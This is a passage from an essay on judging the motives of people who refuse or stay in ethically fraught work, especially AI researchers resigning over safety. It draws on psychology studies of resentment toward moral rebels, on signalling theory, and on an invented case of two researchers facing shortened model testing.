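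People who must rely on the refuser later also have good reason to ask about his motive. Suppose two researchers resign from the same company, one because its model could hurt people and the other because he wants to be seen leaving. Both then apply to a group that tests models confidentially. The group has less reason to expect careful work from the second man, since he will get no applause there. Orwell's two pacifists, who differed only once a German agent approached them, illustrate the same point.

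Motive also affects how well someone reasons about what to do. A researcher will probably overestimate how many people will listen if she would enjoy resigning in public, or how badly things would go without her if she would enjoy being the only responsible person left. Her estimate could still be correct, but she should ask someone else to check it.

### Why people resent refusers

People who accuse refusers have motives too. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, reported four experiments on how people judge someone who refuses on principle to do what they have just done themselves. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)* summarizes the first, which had 60 participants. Some made a speech against their own views and then rated a person who had refused to make one. They liked him 1.19 standard deviations less than someone who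 had complied. Observers who had made no speech preferred the refuser, by 0.72 standard deviations.

The other three experiments used a detective game described in *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017). Participants chose the most likely burglar from three suspects. The researchers had written the descriptions so that the only Black suspect, who had a criminal record and no alibi, looked the most guilty. Participants then saw a form on which someone else had apparently refused to choose, on the grounds that the task was offensive.

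In the second experiment, with 49 people, those who had accused the Black suspect rated the refuser at −0.67 on average and a person who had complied at 0.50. A difference that size could fairly easily arise by chance (p = 0.10). The difference was clearer in the third experiment, with 117 men (0.53 for the refuser and 1.63 for the complier), and observers showed no reliable preference. Participants seemed to dislike the refuser because they thought he would dislike them. In the fourth experiment, people who had first written about a quality they were proud of did not reject him.

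If a friend spends her evenings at a soup kitchen, you might take her example as an opinion about what is right, or as a sign that she is better than you at doing what you both think right (Monin, 2007). The second probably hurts more. A researcher who already thinks his company is reckless may learn from a colleague's resignation only that she acted on that belief and he didn't.

This evidence isn't strong. Replication Index argues that so many results just reaching significance would be unlikely without some questionable research practices. When another researcher repeated the fourth experiment online with 75 people, the refuser again got lower ratings than the complier (0.27 and 0.98), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels* lists this replication and one other, and counts both as failures. Bressan (2019) defends the original in *Confounds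 in “Failed” Replications*, pointing out that the online participants typically wrote 29 words about their good qualities, compared with 112 in the laboratory, and that the supposed peer they judged was typically 15 years older or younger. The short essays could explain why writing about themselves had less effect, but not why people who wrote no such essay showed less dislike of the refuser.

Two other experiments, with 207 and 204 participants, found no resentment. In *Evaluating Others If They Stand Up for Their Moral Convictions*, Cramwinckel, van den Bos and van Dijk asked students who mostly supported gay rights to write essays opposing those rights, then showed them a note from someone who had refused. Those who had complied still rated the refuser as moral, competent and likeable. Perhaps people resent a refuser mainly when he points out a wrong they hadn't noticed, as in the detective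 game. But this doesn't explain Monin's first experiment, in which people also knew they were arguing against their own views.

### What resentment implies about the charge

Minson and Monin (2012), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 students who ate meat for three words that came to mind about vegetarians, and 47 per cent of them gave at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous" or "preachy". On a scale from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral), the students expected vegetarians to rate themselves at 2.02 and to rate meat eaters at −0.87. The wider the gap a student expected, the more negative the student's words tended to be (a correlation of −0.52).

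In a second study, 255 meat eaters rated vegetarians either before or after considering how vegetarians would judge them. Those who considered this first were slightly more negative, averaging 3.79 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.62 for the others. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, which is a mild effect on people's opinions and does not amount to hatred.

In a follow-up survey, meat eaters expected vegetarians to rate meat eaters' morality at −1.14, but the vegetarians' actual average was −0.33. Vegetarians looked down on meat eaters a little, but much less than meat eaters thought. People who accuse a refuser of feeling superior may be making the same mistake, especially if he has said nothing about them.

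None of this shows that a resentful accuser is wrong. Minson and Monin set aside whether the do-gooder's choice is actually moral, and someone can notice real vanity in a colleague because he envies her. But resentment makes the accusation weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 refusers are self-indulgent. Colleagues who went along accuse 40 of those 50 and, because they feel judged, 30 of the other 50. Their accusations are right 40 times in 70, or 57 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than the 50 per cent they would get by accusing refusers at random. Outsiders accuse 30 of the self-indulgent refusers and only 10 of the others, so they are right 75 per cent of the time.

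Outsiders have prejudices too. *Moral contamination* reports that people judge a good deed partly by the history of the person who did it. In one scenario, a man runs into a burning building to save a child's kitten, and readers learn either that he works with homeless people or that he has committed terrible crimes. He acts on impulse, so he has no time to form an ulterior motive. Someone who already thinks badly of AI researchers may likewise attribute a researcher's resignation to vanity, or a decision to stay to greed.

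Refusers may be just as unfair to people who go along. Replication Index predicts that rebels would dislike obedient people, though the experiments didn't test this. If the prediction is right, we should also discount what people who have left AI companies say about the motives of those who stayed.

### What a price shows

An accuser can get better evidence by looking at what someone lost by refusing, as Williams suggested. People who study signalling explain that this works because a signal is informative if it would require too great a sacrifice from someone who lacks the quality it is supposed to show.

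Suppose a researcher who refuses loses a job worth *k* to him but gains a reputation worth *r*. If he cares about the people at risk, refusing is worth a further *c* to him, and he refuses if *r* + *c* is greater than *k*. If he doesn't care about them, *c* is zero, so he refuses only if *r* is greater than *k*. Let *k* be 100, *r* be 20, and *c* be 90 for the sincere researcher. He refuses, because 110 is more than 100, while the pretender stays for the salary. But if refusing brings fame, a book contract and invitations to speak, worth 120 in all, both of them refuse, and we can no longer tell them apart by the salary they gave up.

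We should count only the fame a person could expect, since nobody resigns for attention he doesn't foresee. Coxon gave up unvested shares. He had arranged newspaper coverage, but he could hardly have expected more than a hundred million views. His sacrifice is therefore still decent evidence of sincerity, though weaker than if he had left quietly.

Governments have tested claims of conscience by attaching burdens to them. *My Conscience May Be My Guide* describes how American conscientious objectors to war had to show that they had lived consistently with their beliefs and be willing to do alternative service. Few people applied, and fewer succeeded. The law that later let doctors and nurses decline to take part in abortions set no such conditions. Alternative service would put off someone who only wanted to stay at home, but not someone who wanted people to admire him for his principles.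 It could also put off a sincere man with a sick mother to look after, so unwillingness to do it doesn't necessarily show that an objector is insincere.

An insider has more trouble showing her sincerity through sacrifice, because staying usually pays well. She may be sincere but have no way to show it until she risks her salary or standing, for example by objecting to a release. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) found that people feel less warmly towards colleagues who raise moral objections, but that this effect is smaller when the objector has legitimate power. So an objection from a junior researcher is usually better evidence of sincerity than the same objection from her director.

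People also judge a good deed harshly when it benefits the person who does it. *The tainted altruism effect* repeats experiments about a man who owns a chain of department stores. In one version he gives several million dollars to a children's hospital because the publicity will bring in customers, and in another he spends the money on advertising. People tend to think worse of him for the donation, although only the donation helps the hospital. Critics who despise a famous refuser but never think about his colleagues who kept quiet may be making a similar mistake.

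### Grandstanding and virtue signalling

The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke call it moral grandstanding when someone joins a public moral discussion to make others think she is morally impressive. A grandstander may believe everything she says and may be right, but she wants recognition enough that she would be disappointed if nobody thought better of her. Tosi and Warmke argue that grandstanding does harm when many people do it, because they compete to sound more outraged than one another and listeners become cynical about moral talk. But they advise against accusing individuals, since it is hard to tell who is grandstanding.

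Neil Levy, another philosopher, defends what people mockingly call virtue signalling. When many people publicly condemn a practice, a listener learns how many hold that view and how confidently, and can reasonably take this into account. Those who speak up can provide this evidence without meaning to show off. If forty researchers say their company's tests are inadequate, an outsider who can't assess the tests has some reason to worry.

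Levy's defence works only if people's public statements depend on what they believe. If all forty would have condemned the tests anyway because their friends admire people who do, the outsider has learned only what their friends admire. So Levy can be right about sincere signals while Tosi and Warmke are right that grandstanding makes signals less useful. Insiders can grandstand too. An executive who tells every interviewer how much the danger troubles him may want recognition as much as someone who resigns on television.

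### Questions to ask oneself

People can usually put these doubts to themselves more easily than to a stranger. The following questions apply equally to someone thinking of refusing and to someone thinking of staying.

- *Would I do this if nobody knew?* A public protest would be pointless in secret, so a refuser should ask whether she would be content for a colleague to make the same protest and get the credit. An insider should ask whether he would still stay if he could never tell anyone what he had prevented.
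- *Whom does my reasoning mention?* Each can write down the reasons and underline whoever they are about. "I couldn't live with myself" and "they need someone like me there" are both about the writer. A reason that contains "I" can still be fine, as "I can't do this to them" is, if "them" refers to somebody in particular.
- *What result would change my mind?* An insider should name an event and a date, such as a release without the agreed tests. A refuser who expects to slow the company down should say what would show her that she had not. One who thinks the work wrong whatever its effects can't name such a result, but she can say what change in the work would make it acceptable.
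- *Have I looked for a less dramatic option?* A refuser might be able to decline one project, change teams or take her evidence to an outside evaluator. Insiders are less used to this question, but staying can be dramatic too, for someone who thinks of himself as the only obstacle to disaster. He might be able to train a successor, or share the work with someone who wouldn't feel so important doing it.

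### Ines and Daniel

Ines and Daniel are invented researchers who test whether their company's new model can break into computer systems. Managers have cut the testing from six weeks to two. Ines resigns and posts a short statement of her reasons, while Daniel stays.

Suppose Ines first asked for the missing four weeks and then showed her results to the outside evaluators, who had no power to delay the release. Her notes are about hospitals whose systems the model might shut down. She offered to let a better-known colleague make the statement, but he declined. She also told her manager she would come back if the company restored the tests. On these facts, she does well on all four questions.

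Suppose she posts the same statement, but her manager had offered to delay the release if she ran the missing tests herself. She refused because a journalist was expecting her to resign on Friday. When a colleague published a similar warning on Thursday, she was annoyed that he had got there first. She does badly, although a reader of her statement couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Daniel might stay because he can finish the most important test in two weeks. He has told a friend outside the company that he will leave if managers release the model despite a serious failure, and she has agreed to hold him to it. He is also teaching a newcomer to run the test so the work won't depend on him. In another version, he has moved his deadline for leaving twice and no longer opens the results that upset him. When a more experienced tester applies to join the team, he finds reasons to reject her because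 he likes being the one who worries. In both versions, he comes to work every morning and tells his friends he is staying to make the model safer.

These answers don't show who chose rightly. The vain Ines may be right to leave if the company would have ignored any tests she ran, and the conscientious Daniel may be wrong to stay if his test mainly reassures customers about a dangerous model. But her vanity and his evasions are good reasons for each of them to reconsider.

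### What self-examination can miss

Ines and Daniel might also deceive themselves when they answer the questions. Minson and Monin's 47 meat eaters rated their own morality at 1.60 on average, and that of most other meat eaters at 0.21. They were probably flattering themselves, though they may have been an unusually good group of students. People who do this will probably also flatter themselves when they ask whether they would act well in secret. Questions about what they have already done are harder to get wrong. Daniel can check whether he has opened the results, and his friend can check whether he moved his deadline.

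Self-examination can also do harm. Thinking about one's own modesty, for instance, tends to spoil it. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams leaves room for an "intelligent innocence" in people who understand a virtue but don't think of themselves as having it. Someone who asks herself every night whether she is pure enough is still thinking about herself. It is probably better to go through the questions once before deciding, perhaps with a friend who will disagree, and again when something important changes.

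Even if Ines still can't tell why she wants to resign, she can compare what will probably happen if she goes or stays, and ask what she owes to the people the model might harm. She shouldn't stay just to prove to herself that she isn't vain, because that decision would also be about her self-image.
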